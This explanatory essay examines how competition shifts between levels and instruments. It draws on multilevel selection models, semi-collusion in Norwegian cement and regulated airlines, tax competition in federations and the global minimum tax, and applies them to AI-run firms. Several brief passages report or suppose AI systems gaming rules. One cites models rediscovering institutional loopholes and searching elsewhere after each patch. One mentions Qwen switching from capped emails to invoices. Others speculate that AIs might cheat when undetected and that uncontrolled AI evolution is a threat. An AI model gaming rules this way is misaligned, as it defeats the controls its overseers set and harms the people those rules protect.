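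Policing starts to spread when relatedness is lower than 1 minus the share of its strength that each member loses to complete policing. Four unrelated firms would adopt it even if each lost up to 75% of its strength. Close relatives wouldn't, since they already hold back from competing with each other. Copies of one AI model might count as very close relatives, but only if each treats the others' success as its own. Copies told to maximize separate accounts may behave like strangers.

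In Frank's model, weak enforcement reduces damage by less than the share of attempts it blocks. Suppose a parent blocks half of all attempts by four unrelated firms to grab from one another, and the attempts cost nothing. The firms respond by trying harder, investing 1.2 instead of 0.75. Half of that still gets through, so the damage falls only from 75% to 60%. To halve the damage to 37.5%, the parent must block 80% of the attempts.

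Frank compares members of such a group to a deep-sea fish that explodes when brought to the surface. If the parent suddenly stopped enforcing its rules, firms used to investing 1.2 would do far more damage than firms that had never had rules. Strict enforcement can also reduce attempts to compete, if those attempts cost enough.

Suppressing competition inside a group doesn't by itself make the group perform well. Honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers, which leaves more of the reproduction to the queen, but Frank notes that this need not make the colony more productive. Biologists commonly hold that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level. For groups to become well adapted, they have to differ, and the worse ones have to die and be replaced by better ones. A delivery federation with no rivals could be free of internal conflict and still deliver slowly.

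### How much rivalry between groups is enough

Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, calculated how strong selection between groups must be, relative to selection inside them, for cooperation to last. Their model has a very large number of groups, including some that start out almost fully cooperative. Cooperation survives if the relative strength exceeds:

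rarity × (gain from defecting among cooperators) / (advantage of an all-cooperator group over an all-defector group)

Rarity here measures how few highly cooperative groups there are at the start. It equals 1 when groups are spread evenly between no cooperation and full cooperation.

With the fitness numbers from the two federations, a defector among cooperators gains 1 and an all-cooperator group has an advantage of 4, so the threshold strength of selection between groups is 0.25. Long-run average fitness is 10 at or below this threshold, 12 at a strength of 0.5 and 13 at a strength of 1. If an institution reduces the fitness a member loses by cooperating from 1 to 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.042. Good rules inside groups can therefore replace most of the competition between groups that would otherwise be needed to sustain cooperation.

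Some groups do best with a mixture of behaviors. A corporate group, for example, might want two thirds of its firms to share staff and the rest to specialize. Cooney and colleagues found that in such cases, average payoffs never exceed those of a group in which everyone cooperates, however strong the rivalry between groups. They call this the shadow of lower-level selection. In one version of their model, a group's payoff is 0.67 at the ideal mixture and 0.5 with full cooperation, so even unlimited rivalry between groups yields an average payoff of only 0.5, with one third of the members cooperating. *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (2021) proves that this limit holds for every group payoff that peaks at an intermediate level of cooperation.

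Demanding too much cooperation can also backfire. Cooney and colleagues let cooperators choose an effort level. The ideal level is 5, which gives a payoff of 25 if everyone keeps to it. When rivalry between groups is only moderately strong, a norm of 5 can collapse because defectors gain so much from such generous partners. If the strength of that rivalry equals the rarity of cooperative groups, the payoff under a norm of 5 falls to zero, while a norm of 2.5 yields 12.5.

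More rivalry between groups can favor unequal power and selfish leadership inside them. In *The evolution of power and the divergence of cooperative norms* (2016), Michael Makowsky and Paul Smaldino simulated some groups that gave members an equal say in dealings with outsiders and others that gave the rich more say. Without direct conflict between groups, the most cooperative groups won. As raids and wars became more frequent, selection increasingly favored groups with unequal power. These groups kept both cooperative members, who produced the resources for fighting, and selfish leaders, who used those resources ruthlessly.

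Frank's model gives a similar result, since members with slightly more resources do most of the policing. Whether this applies to AI-run groups depends on how owners assign authority. A parent company that gave its most profitable subsidiary control over the others would closely resemble the simulation, unlike one that kept the same AI system in charge regardless of what the subsidiaries earned.

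### Would selection act more strongly on AI-run firms?

The writer Gwern Branwen once asked why the most efficient company of fifty years ago hasn't cloned itself and taken over every market. He answered that companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel builds on this in *What fully automated firms will look like*, arguing that an AI-run firm could copy its best manager, or a whole team that works well together, as often as it could pay for the computing. Patel expects such firms to evolve in ways that human firms can't, though he is only "25% sure" that his picture is roughly right.

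For selection to act strongly on AI-run firms, they must vary, copy themselves faithfully, turn over quickly and exist in large numbers.

Of the conditions for selection between groups, faithful copying is the one human firms meet least well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that competition, limited resources and even replication are not enough for evolution. A spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, because much of a company's character comes from its senior people. If the resemblance fades after four generations, selection cannot accumulate over more than four. DNA copying, by contrast, has an error rate of about one per hundred million letters in each generation. Bankruptcy removes bad firms, but Yudkowsky attributes most of what makes a good firm work to human design.

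AI removes much of this objection, since a computer can copy a model's weights and instructions exactly. But a firm also has customers, contracts and a reputation, which a copy would have to acquire separately. The same model's results can also vary widely between runs, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did in CEO-Bench, so an owner who copies the best performer may be copying one that was mostly lucky.

Perfect copying also leaves selection no differences between firms to act on, so the Price equation gives zero. Yudkowsky describes a proposal to limit variation among self-copying nanodevices by encrypting their instructions so that any small error makes them useless. An AI platform could similarly refuse to run altered copies. Many firms may also rent the same few models, and would then differ mainly in their instructions, records and products.

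However, AI-run firms don't have to wait for accidental differences. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which adaptation by natural selection alone can take arbitrarily long after the environment changes if the best behavior starts out rare. Lineages that learn and pass on what they learned adapt faster, provided the learning works well enough. Those that also generate and test variants of themselves adapt faster still, but the benefit grows slowly with the number of variants. In the most favorable case it is roughly proportional to the logarithm of that number, so going from 10 variants to 1,000 only triples it.

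Directed search can also speed up mistakes. Lo and Zhao find that when an agent judges its variants by the wrong target, testing more of them moves it toward the wrong behavior faster. Selection on real results may eventually correct this, but perhaps slowly. A parent company that scored its AI-run firms on market share could thus turn them all into heavy spenders long before any went bankrupt.

AI-run firms could differ from human ones most in how quickly they are replaced. Suppose a type of firm has 1% of a market and grows 10% more per round than the rest. It needs about 48 rounds to reach half the market, which is half a century if a round takes a year, but less than a year if owners can found, test and replace firms every week. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that selection can also have dramatic effects in a single step, without building anything complex, if a rare type already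 has what it needs to spread. Firms that ignore spending limits might be such a type.

There could also be very many AI-run firms, because starting one is cheap. But easy copying might instead reduce their number. Patel asks why a firm would pay another company's markup when it could copy the necessary workers itself, and he expects firms to become much larger. He doesn't think a single giant is inevitable, because a firm's internal plans can drift away from what customers want, and market profits and losses help to correct them. Still, a market of a few giants would leave few firms to select among, even if each could copy its staff perfectly.

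Someone also has to decide which firms get copied. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) discuss a distinction that the biologist Viktor Müller and colleagues draw between "breeder" settings, where people control which AI systems reproduce, and open "ecosystems". Today's AI-run firms are in breeder settings. Few if any earn enough to pay for their own copies, so for now their owners can stop the copying by not funding it. Müller and colleagues consider uncontrolled evolution of AI a grave threat. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) report that their critic Boudry agrees about the danger but calls their view of how close it is "overstated". They answer that a lack of certainty is no reason to put off precautions.

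### Groups of copied minds

Copying could almost eliminate internal competition. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered software that imitates individual human brains. A company could save such a mind when it was rested and alert, start a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. It could also test teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep the best result. Minds that objected to deletion would be less productive. In a very competitive market, wages would fall to the cost of the hardware, and even a modest advantage for the other minds could leave the objectors unable to pay for the hardware they need to exist.

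Shulman calls a group of copies that accept this a superorganism. Regular resets to the saved version also keep the copies' aims from drifting apart. In terms of the Price equation, selection inside the group then has almost no variation to act on, so nearly all selection takes place between groups. Current AI models come closer to this uniformity than human brains ever have, because they start each new task from the same saved weights, but models that keep long-term notes can still drift.

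A government might ban superorganisms, but Shulman expects competition between countries to undermine the ban, because a country that allowed them could grow much faster. Superorganisms could also be dangerous in a war. If a first strike would destroy the enemy but kill 90% of the attacker's population, individuals who care about their own survival have a strong reason not to launch it. A superorganism has no conflict among its members and could replace the lost copies once it had new hardware, so it would be more willing to start a war with another group.

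### Fewer units, slower turnover

Large units are usually few. Cooney and colleagues also studied a finite population, in which the strength of selection between groups that cooperation needs grows with group size and falls with the number of groups. They assume that competition inside groups runs faster than competition between them. For twelve firms with the costs and benefits from the federation example, their formula gives these thresholds:

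| Grouping | Required strength of selection between groups |
|---|---|
| 6 groups of 2 | 0.06 |
| 4 groups of 3 | 0.25 |
| 3 groups of 4 | 0.75 |
| 2 groups of 6 | No strength is enough |

Six groups of two, the easiest case here, also wasted the least in the two-round contest. Rules inside the groups again help a great deal. With three groups of four, rules that cut the cost of cooperating to 0.2 lower the threshold from 0.75 to 0.125.

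Adding groups does not always increase cooperation, though. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, where individuals can return favors, cooperation rises with the number of groups and then levels off. When the total population is fixed at 120, adding groups also makes each group smaller. Dividing the population then increases cooperation if the benefit of cooperating is low, reduces it if the benefit is intermediate, and has no effect if the benefit is high.

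Large units also tend to last longer, so selection between them is slower. Frank uses cancer as an example. Tumor cells normally die with their host, but they multiply too quickly for selection between hosts to stop them in time. An AI-run corporate group could have a similar problem if its agents changed every day and the group faced a real test of survival only once a decade. According to Harré, AI agents adapt in milliseconds, people in days or weeks, and institutional rules in months or years. Rules against harmful competition would have to hold up through thousands of rounds of change among the agents before the group's survival was tested in the market.

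Competition at higher levels can therefore be intense yet produce little selection. In Münster's model, effort freed inside groups can go into conflict between them, but the losers don't necessarily disappear, as China's delivery war showed. States and blocs disappear even more rarely than large companies, and a world with a single top-level unit would have no selection at that level. Rivalry among a few large units may waste as much as rivalry among many small ones while doing much less to replace bad units with better ones.

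### Which values survive

The history of life gives some reason to doubt the common fear that selection among AI systems would remove every aim except growth. The fear is that a firm that spent money on anything else would lose to one that didn't. Plankton have competed for scarce light and nutrients for a very long time, yet no single type has replaced all the others. When one type becomes very common, others can prosper by exploiting its weaknesses. Friendship and anger at cheats probably also arose from fierce competition, because people who worked together could beat those who didn't.

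This argument depends on conditions that AI systems may not meet. Cooperation is worthwhile when the parties have similar power, gain from trade, meet repeatedly, remember past behavior and can punish cheats. AI systems might remember and monitor better than people do, but differences in power could become far larger. People also follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences every time. AI systems might be able to, and might then cheat whenever they expected to get away with it.

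Experiments with language models have given mixed results. According to a review in *The Energy Society* (2026), survival pressure made models in a debate compete too much and perform worse, but led to more cooperative social structures in a simulated society. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) had agents play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Agents cooperated more when they played repeatedly and also belonged to rival groups, mainly because they cooperated with their own group. These agents adjusted their behavior to the situation and did not evolve, so the results are only indirect evidence about selection.

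Even if cooperative values survive, they may cover only those who can help or hurt a group. A corporate group of AI-run firms could have strong reasons to deal honestly with its own subsidiaries and with large rivals, but few reasons to care about people it neither employs nor sells to. Those people would need rules that protect them regardless of their usefulness to the group.

### Selection among rules

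The rules of organizations can also spread or die out. Harré models this with an equation in which a set of rules becomes more common if its fitness is above average. Fitness is the benefit an organization gets from the rules minus the cost of running them. If strict rules bring a benefit of 10 at a cost of 4, and loose rules bring a benefit of 8 at a cost of 1, the loose rules spread because their fitness is 7 rather than 6, even though the strict rules make members work together better.

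One of Harré's examples is a penalty that grows with each offense. In a prisoner's dilemma where cheating always cuts a player's jail time by one year, the institution adds 0.4 years for every offense on record. Once the record reaches three, the penalty is 1.2 years, which is more than the player gains by cheating. Such a rule is probably easier to apply to AI agents than to people, because software can keep the record automatically. However, an agent that could restart under a new name would clear its record and avoid the larger penalties.

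Harré also extends the Price equation to organizations with both people and AI systems, adding terms for selection among people, selection among AIs and the interaction between the two. The interaction terms pair one side's fitness with the other side's performance. They follow naturally from the original equation if people and AIs work in pairs that succeed or fail together. If a firm hires and replaces people and AIs separately, it is less clear what the terms measure.

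In this framework, the benefit of a set of rules is a weighted sum of how well the people do, how well the AIs do and how well the two fit together. A firm that needs no human workers would give the people's results zero weight, so rules that harmed people could spread without penalty.

Harré illustrates the theory with cases such as an Amazon scheduling system that gave workers less than eight hours between shifts, which the company eventually abandoned. These cases fit the theory but don't test it, because he doesn't measure any rule's fitness or compare it with alternatives. He lists measuring the interaction terms as an open problem. The operator of a platform for AI-run businesses could begin to measure them by giving similar businesses different rules, then recording which businesses closed and which ones their owners chose to copy.

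## Competition that moves to another instrument when one is restricted

A platform that tests different rules on its businesses also has to check what they do instead when it bans something. A longer list of restrictions may stop the same firms from switching to another instrument. Competition that moves up to larger units is harder to stop, because the rule-maker needs authority over those units.

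### How a price agreement creates a prize

Economists call one form of this shift between instruments semi-collusion. In *Capital Investments and Price Agreements in Semicollusive Markets*, Fershtman and Muller (1986) studied firms that agree on something they can change quickly, such as price, and compete on something slower to change, such as factory capacity. In their survey *Semicollusion*, Steen and Sørgard (2009) explain that price is a natural thing to agree on because rivals can see a price cut and answer it at once, whereas research and advertising budgets are harder to observe.

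Suppose two delivery firms agree to charge $4 more than an order costs them, and 100 customers will buy at that price, for a total margin of $400. Neither firm can now win customers by charging less, but each customer it wins in another way, such as by advertising, is worth $4. If each firm's share of the customers equals its share of the advertising, the firms are in a Tullock contest and each spends $100, so together they lose half the margin. With ten firms, each spends $36, and together they lose nine tenths of it.

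Spending in this contest rises in proportion to the margin. If price competition held the margin at $1, the two firms would spend $25 each on advertising and keep $25 each. Under the agreement each keeps $100, so both still earn more by agreeing on the price.

*Disadvantageous semicollusion* (Fershtman and Gandal, 1994) models two firms that first build capacity and then set a price. If they agree on the price, they divide the customers in proportion to capacity. The table applies the paper's equations, as presented in Steen and Sørgard's survey, to a market of 1,000 possible customers. The keenest customers would pay $10, the others would pay progressively less, and capacity costs $1 per customer.

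| What the firms agree on | Price | Capacity per firm | Sales per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4.00 | 300 | 300 | $900 |
| Price only | $5.00 | 625 | 250 | $625 |
| Price and capacity | $5.50 | 225 | 225 | $1,012.50 |

Firms with no agreement have a reason to limit their capacity, because extra capacity pushes the price down. A price agreement removes this reason and makes capacity the way to get a larger market share. Each firm then builds two and a half times the capacity it uses and spends half its revenue on it, the same fraction as in the advertising contest. Cheaper capacity wouldn't reduce this spending. If capacity cost 50 cents per customer, each firm would build twice as much and still spend $625.

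Firms make such an agreement, even though it might seem foolish, because agreeing on the price is always profitable once the capacity exists. A promise beforehand not to do it therefore isn't believable.

Competing through research is less wasteful, because research can lower costs or improve products. Fershtman and Gandal found that firms do more research under a price agreement, and that their profits can again fall if research is cheap. Steen and Sørgard review later models in which a price agreement can still raise profits if rivals learn enough from each other's research. In one simulation, customers gained more from better products than they lost through higher prices.

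### Norwegian cement

Norway's cement producers had a legal cartel from 1923. A joint sales office decided how much cement to sell at home and divided those sales among the firms in proportion to their capacity. The cartel didn't limit capacity, and the firms exported whatever they couldn't sell at home. Röller and Steen (2005), in *On the Workings of a Cartel*, estimate that the export price didn't cover the full cost of making the cement, including the cost of building the plant.

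After the Second World War the government rationed imported equipment, so firms needed permission to expand. Rationing ended in the mid-1950s. Between 1955 and 1968 production rose by 150% and Norwegian consumption by only 50%. Exports reached 828,000 tonnes in 1968, almost as much as the industry's entire output in 1955.

Over-optimism about demand doesn't explain this. In 1957 one producer forecast that Norwegians would use 1.35 million tonnes in 1967, and actual use was 1.358 million. Röller and Steen also doubt that the firms were trying to scare off newcomers, since producers elsewhere in Europe had the same motive and expanded much later.

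Export data can also test the explanation. If the firms were racing for quotas, growth in the home market should have increased exports, because a quota was worth more and justified building more capacity. Exports should instead have fallen if the firms had also agreed on capacity, because they would have sold more of their cement at home. Steen and Sørgard applied this test to data from 1927 to 1982 in *Semicollusion in the Norwegian Cement Market* and concluded that the race for quotas best explains the expansion of 1956 to 1967. They found no such race before the war, when the home market was much smaller.

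The race was expensive, but the firms still gained from their cartel. By Röller and Steen's estimates, they earned 669 million kroner more between 1955 and 1968 than they would have earned by competing, and a monopoly would have earned another 189 million. The cartel secured about 78% of the possible gain over the period, and 69% in 1968 alone. The cement case is good evidence that rivalry moves to another instrument when one is restricted, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that firms lose by agreeing on price.

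The three firms merged in 1968 and closed the excess capacity during the 1970s. Röller and Steen estimate that competition would have been worth 237 million kroner to customers in 1968 alone.

The cartel had tied quotas to capacity, which gave its members an unusually direct reason to race to build more. Firms may also race to build capacity under looser arrangements. In a model that Steen and Sørgard review, firms bargain over their shares, and each builds spare capacity so that it could flood the market if the bargaining failed.

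### Airlines with regulated fares

From 1938 to 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled fares on flights between American states. It also kept new national airlines out, but the law didn't allow it to limit how many flights an airline offered. In 1974 the economists George Douglas and James Miller argued that competition in flight frequency was close to zero-sum, because with fares fixed, an airline that added a flight took most of its extra passengers from its rivals.

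*How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) reviews this work and related evidence. In 1968, regulated fares were between 20% and nearly 100% above one estimate of long-run competitive costs, yet the airlines made ordinary profits. Much of the difference paid for empty seats. Between 1960 and 1965, airlines filled more than 71% of their seats on routes within California, which the Board didn't regulate. The national airlines' average on regulated routes was over 15 percentage points lower. California's main route was exceptionally busy, so regulation may not account for the whole gap.

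Comparisons among the regulated routes are better evidence. Planes flew emptier on routes where more airlines competed and on longer routes, where margins were generally higher. Both patterns fit the contest formula, in which total spending rises with the number of rivals and the size of the prize. The airline with most flights on a route also seemed to attract more than its proportional share of passengers, which made the contest more decisive than the simple Tullock version.

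When the Board raised fares to improve profits, airlines added flights, and their costs rose until the extra profit was gone. By the early 1970s they were filling less than half their seats. The Board tried to restrict some other instruments, such as first-class and sleeper seating, but left airlines largely free to compete with meals, entertainment and even flight attendants' uniforms.

Passengers did get something for their money, including more departures and often an empty seat beside them. Douglas and Miller compared these benefits with estimates of what passengers' time was worth and found that planes were emptier than the benefits justified on all but fairly short monopoly routes.

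Regulators set those fares, but airlines can produce a similar result by colluding on price. Norway opened its domestic routes to competition in 1994. In *Collude, Compete, or Both?*, Salvanes, Steen and Sørgard (2003) found that the behavior of the two airlines, SAS and Braathens, fitted collusion on price combined with competition on capacity. In *Deregulating Norwegian Airlines*, they found that business departures were closer together in time on routes both airlines served than on routes with a single airline. Two flights at nearly the same hour are a poor use of two planes, but each airline wanted the most popular time.

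Rivalry can also move to a different group of customers. *Disadvantageous Semi-Collusion* (Steen and Sørgard, 2026) models the same industry between 1998 and 2001 as colluding on list prices while competing for contracts with large companies. Other travellers paid more where large customers made up a bigger share of traffic and received bigger rebates. This is a correlation, though the study controls for costs, demand and differences between routes.

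### When rivalry stays put

Competition cannot easily move to another instrument if the restricted one has no close substitute. The United States banned television advertising for tobacco in 1970, and some economists argue that cigarette makers' profits rose because the ban stopped them from spending heavily to compete with each other. If billboards had worked as well as television, the companies would presumably have competed just as hard there. However, a study of the industry between 1971 and 1982 found advertising consistent with the level that would maximize the companies' joint profit, so they may also have been limiting their use of the remaining instruments. In that case, the lack of a substitute explains only part of any rise in profits.

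A contract can also cover several instruments. Among twelve Japanese industries with export cartels between 1950 and 1985, four cartels performed well, and three of those restricted quantity as well as price. Shipping cartels just before the First World War also performed better when they were more tightly organized. These are small samples, and firms that can agree on a long contract may already be better at cooperating.

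An agreement doesn't need to list every instrument if it covers one that limits the rest. CCLE (2026), a South African competition research centre, describes cartels that limit capacity without fixing prices, in which steel producers close blast furnaces or airlines agree not to add seats. These limits also discourage discounts and advertising, because a firm that is already selling all it can make has little to gain from either.

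Which instrument firms agree on first can therefore matter a great deal. An agreement on price tends to push competition into other instruments, but the models Steen and Sørgard review do not produce this result for agreements on research. Cooperation on research may even spread to prices, because a firm that undercut its partners' prices would also risk losing the research partnership. One study found that fewer American firms joined research ventures after the government offered leniency to cartel members who confessed, which suggests that some ventures had been supporting price agreements.

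The third way to stop rivalry from moving to another instrument is to shrink or remove the prize. In the $400 example, the two firms would have no reason to advertise if a rule guaranteed each half the customers. A cap of $1 on the margin would cut their joint advertising from $200 to $50. Price competition also shrinks the prize. British refrigerator makers spent 3.5% to 4% of their sales revenue on advertising in 1958, when they had an agreement on price, and 1.1% in 1968, when they were competing on price. In a wider comparison of British industries, advertising also fell once the authorities stopped tolerating price-fixing, but the result depends on the data set used.

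By these standards, a ban on discounts in the delivery city would be a weak way to reduce rivalry. It would leave several close substitutes for discounts unrestricted and increase the margin on every order, so firms would gain more from winning each one.

### When the rivals are AI-run

AI-run firms may not need an agreement to create extra profits worth competing for. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a study of German petrol stations in places with only two competitors. Margins rose by 28% when both adopted pricing software, while stations without a local competitor didn't change their prices. The study concerned prices, so it doesn't show whether the stations spent the extra margin on competing in other ways.

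AI systems may also be good at finding instruments that a rule doesn't cover. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained models to maximize their scores in simulations of 32 real sets of rules, and the models rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that institutions later closed. Nobody had told the models to look for loopholes, and after each new patch they searched in another direction. Qwen's switch from capped emails to invoices is a small example from a trial with real money. AI systems probably search faster than a team of lawyers would, but neither case shows this.

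A firm can also replace the AI system that acts for it. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) treats this as a problem for regulators, who choose rules with one set of AI systems in mind and may soon face another. For example, a cap on advertising might work well until the release of a new model that is much better at winning customers through personal recommendations.

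Other evidence suggests that rivalry between AI systems might not move at all. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated two sellers whose learning algorithms set both their prices and their bids for advertising space. The algorithms learned to bid less, whereas semi-collusion would imply high prices and fierce bidding. When customers faced high costs in searching through many products, the savings on advertising were large enough to bring prices below the competitive level. Data on more than 2,000 search terms at Amazon show a matching pattern, with lower prices where high search costs and heavy use of algorithms coincide. The Amazon evidence is indirect, since Zhao and Berman had to infer search costs and algorithm use from rankings, sales and price movements.

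These algorithms competed less on both instruments without a formal agreement, but they were learning to set both. An AI system that also controlled delivery times and product design would have more ways to compete, and sustained restraint on all of them might be harder to reach.

Formal contracts between AI-run firms might also cover more instruments than those between human-run firms. This conjecture rests on the idea that AI could make long contracts cheaper to write and monitor. It is most plausible where someone already has access to the firms' records. A parent company in the delivery city could read its four firms' advertising, courier and software budgets every hour and limit them together. Two rival parents would first have to share their records with each other, and a contract between them to restrain competition would be illegal in most countries.

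## Federations: competition between member states and its limits

Governments, unlike most companies, can openly agree not to compete. States, provinces and cities use subsidies and low taxes to compete for employers, and in a federation a higher government can limit this competition. Federations are therefore a good place to study whether restricted competition disappears or shifts elsewhere.

### Why competing governments tax too little

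*Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* (Zodrow and Mieszkowski, 1986) models a country of many identical towns. The country has a fixed amount of capital, such as machines and offices, which can move freely between towns. Each town taxes the capital within its borders to pay for public services and tries to make its own residents as well off as possible.

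Suppose that raising the tax rate by a tenth drives away 2% of a town's capital. Then a tax increase that costs residents $1 in income from their land brings in only about 80 cents for services. The town should therefore raise the tax only if residents value another dollar of services at $1.25 or more. In general, the threshold is 1/(1 − e), where e is the percentage of capital lost when the tax rate rises by 1%. If capital becomes more mobile and e rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the threshold rises from $1.25 to $2.

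If all the towns raised their taxes together, no capital would leave, because taxes would have risen everywhere. Its owners would earn less after tax, and a dollar of services would cost residents exactly a dollar. Acting alone, each town gives up services its residents want because it fears losing capital, though it would lose none if the other towns raised their taxes too. Services for businesses, such as roads, are also underfunded, even though they make a town more attractive to capital.

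This competition does harm without any spending on a contest, so the dissipation rate would not measure that harm. The harm could grow if AI-run firms become common, because a firm with no staff or offices could change its legal home more easily than a car factory can. However, the computers it runs on are as hard to move as any other machines.

### Two governments taxing the same profits

A second tier of government can instead push taxes too high. Keen's *Vertical Tax Externalities in the Theory of Fiscal Federalism* (1998) reviewed how one tier's taxes shrink the other's tax base. In 2002 Keen and Christos Kotsogiannis combined this effect with competition between states.

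Suppose a state taxes $1 billion of profits at 10%, and the federal government taxes the same profits at 20%. If the state raises its rate to 11% and $20 million of profits leave, it still collects $7.8 million more than before.

If those profits move to a neighboring state with a 10% rate, the neighbor gains $2 million and the federal government loses nothing. The state ignores its neighbor's gain, so it will tend to tax too little. If the profits leave the country, the federal government loses $4 million. The state ignores this loss too, so it will tend to tax too much. The two effects cancel out here if two thirds of the departing profits go to the neighbor.

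When governments want only what their citizens want, dividing a federation into more and smaller states makes people worse off, whether taxes start out too low or too high. Smaller states take even less account of their effect on others, which pushes taxes further in the wrong direction.

AI-run firms could face the same problem even where no government is involved. If a platform and a delivery firm's parent company each take a share of the firm's sales, neither has much reason to consider what the other loses when high charges drive customers away. An added layer can therefore make a firm worse off even if it reduces rivalry.

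The case for competition is stronger when governments want revenue for themselves. Economists call such a government a Leviathan. Keen and Kotsogiannis (2003), in *Leviathan and Capital Tax Competition in Federations*, found that two tiers of Leviathans tax far too much and that adding more states makes consumers better off. Adding states also increases total tax revenue, presumably because the original taxes were high enough to shrink the economy.

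### Swiss towns

Brülhart and Jametti (2008), in *Does Tax Competition Tame the Leviathan?*, looked for both kinds of government in Switzerland, where towns and cantons tax the same incomes and set their own rates. They treated each canton as a small federation and its towns as the member states, and used data on up to 130 towns in five years between 1985 and 2001. The figures here come from a draft of the paper, which was published in 2019.

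In 38 of the towns, residents set taxes by a show of hands at a public meeting. Another 36 had to hold referendums on large fiscal decisions. In the other 56, elected officials had more control, so Brülhart and Jametti classed these towns as more likely to be Leviathans. They tested how tax rates varied with a town's share of its canton's population, since a small town faces more competition inside the canton.

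Among towns with public meetings, smaller ones had higher taxes, which fits the case in which the damage to the other tier outweighs the competition between towns. Among towns run by officials, the relationship was weaker or reversed. The estimates also imply that without competition inside the canton, towns run by officials would tax 148% more than similar towns with public meetings, or 45% more than towns with meetings or referendums.

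The evidence that competition lowered the officials' taxes is weaker than the evidence that it affected the two kinds of town differently. The main estimates for the officials' towns suggest lower taxes in smaller towns, but are also statistically compatible with no effect. The result was clearer for personal income taxes, which bring in about 70% of town revenue and fell significantly in five of six estimates.

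The towns' voting systems also weren't assigned at random. Conservative voters might prefer both low taxes and a particular way of deciding on them. Brülhart and Jametti controlled for language, age and geography, but they couldn't compare a town before and after a change of system because none of the towns had changed its system by 2000.

If the finding is right, whether to restrict competition between units depends on what the people or systems running them want. An owner has more reason to keep AI-run subsidiaries competing if they try to enlarge their own budgets than if they already serve customers well.

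### A floor under corporate tax

In October 2021 more than 135 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for companies with annual revenue above €750 million. If such a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 9%, it owes another €6 million. It owes less if it has staff and buildings there, because the rules exempt some profit in proportion to payroll and physical assets.

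The low-tax country can collect the top-up tax itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and then other countries where the company operates. A tax haven that refuses to take part may therefore only be giving the revenue to other countries. Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026), in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, found that countries were more likely to adopt their own top-up tax if more of the home countries of their biggest foreign investors collected the tax from parent companies.

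Koch and colleagues studied 223 tax systems. The average corporate tax rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 24.7% in 2015 to 23.3% in 2021, then rose to 24.2% by 2025. In tax havens it rose from 13.3% to 14.6% after 2021. The pandemic also left governments short of money in those years, so the agreement may not explain the whole increase. By 2026, 155 of the 218 systems with data had adopted none of the agreement's main taxes.

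The OECD (2026) estimates that the minimum tax will narrow differences in effective tax rates between countries by 19% to 25% and reduce profit shifting to low-tax countries by 23% to 45%. These figures come from comparing the current rules with a scenario without them, and the effects may take time to appear.

Evidence from company accounts covers only 2024. *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, the OECD's study of that year, compared companies just above the €750 million threshold with companies just below it. Effective tax rates rose, with no statistically significant fall in investment or jobs. WDEZ reported an estimated revenue gain of €79 billion to €109 billion, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts. The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* applies other research to the estimated 1.7-point rise in tax rates and predicts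 that investment will fall by about 8%. A single year of data can't rule out such a fall, since companies plan factories well in advance.

### From tax rates to credits

The minimum tax restricts low rates much more than it restricts handing the money back. Suppose a company earns €100 million in a country with a 15% tax, has no exempt profit there, and receives €5 million from the government to build a laboratory. What it keeps depends on the form of the payment:

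| Form of the €5 million | Tax rate under the rules | Top-up tax | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tax credit | 10% | €5 million | Nothing |
| Refundable credit, payable in cash | 14.3% | €0.75 million | €4.25 million |
| Credit covered by the 2026 exemption | 15% | Nothing | €5 million |

The rules subtract an ordinary credit from the tax a company has paid, but they treat a refundable credit as extra income. The 2026 exemption, part of a package agreed that January, adds certain credits for spending or production back to the tax paid. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* (2026) explains that this addition is capped, normally at 5.5% of the company's local payroll or of the yearly depreciation of its physical assets, whichever is higher. The company would need about €91 million of local payroll or depreciation to receive the full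 €5 million.

Koch and colleagues list countries that have introduced or redesigned tax credits to suit the rules, including Belgium, Brazil, Hungary, Ireland and Singapore. Bermuda raised its corporate tax from zero to 15% for large multinationals and created credits to keep them there. Ireland kept its 12.5% rate and Hungary its 9% rate, and both added top-up taxes. Poorer countries may lose out, because a tax holiday requires no cash from the budget, whereas a government may have to pay a refundable credit even to a company that owes no tax.

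The Swiss canton of Zug gives an idea of how much of the competition has moved from taxes to subsidies. It expected about 200 million francs a year in extra net revenue from the minimum tax. According to MME (2025), a Swiss law firm, voters approved up to 150 million francs a year in subsidies to companies from 2026 to 2028. If Zug spends the maximum, three quarters of the expected gain will go back to businesses, though not always to the ones that paid the tax.

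Basel-Stadt raised its tax on large profits from 13.04% to 14.53%, according to KPMG (2026). RegFollower (2025) reported that the canton's voters also approved a fund of 150 million to 500 million francs a year, mostly for innovation, which can pay companies through refundable credits or grants.

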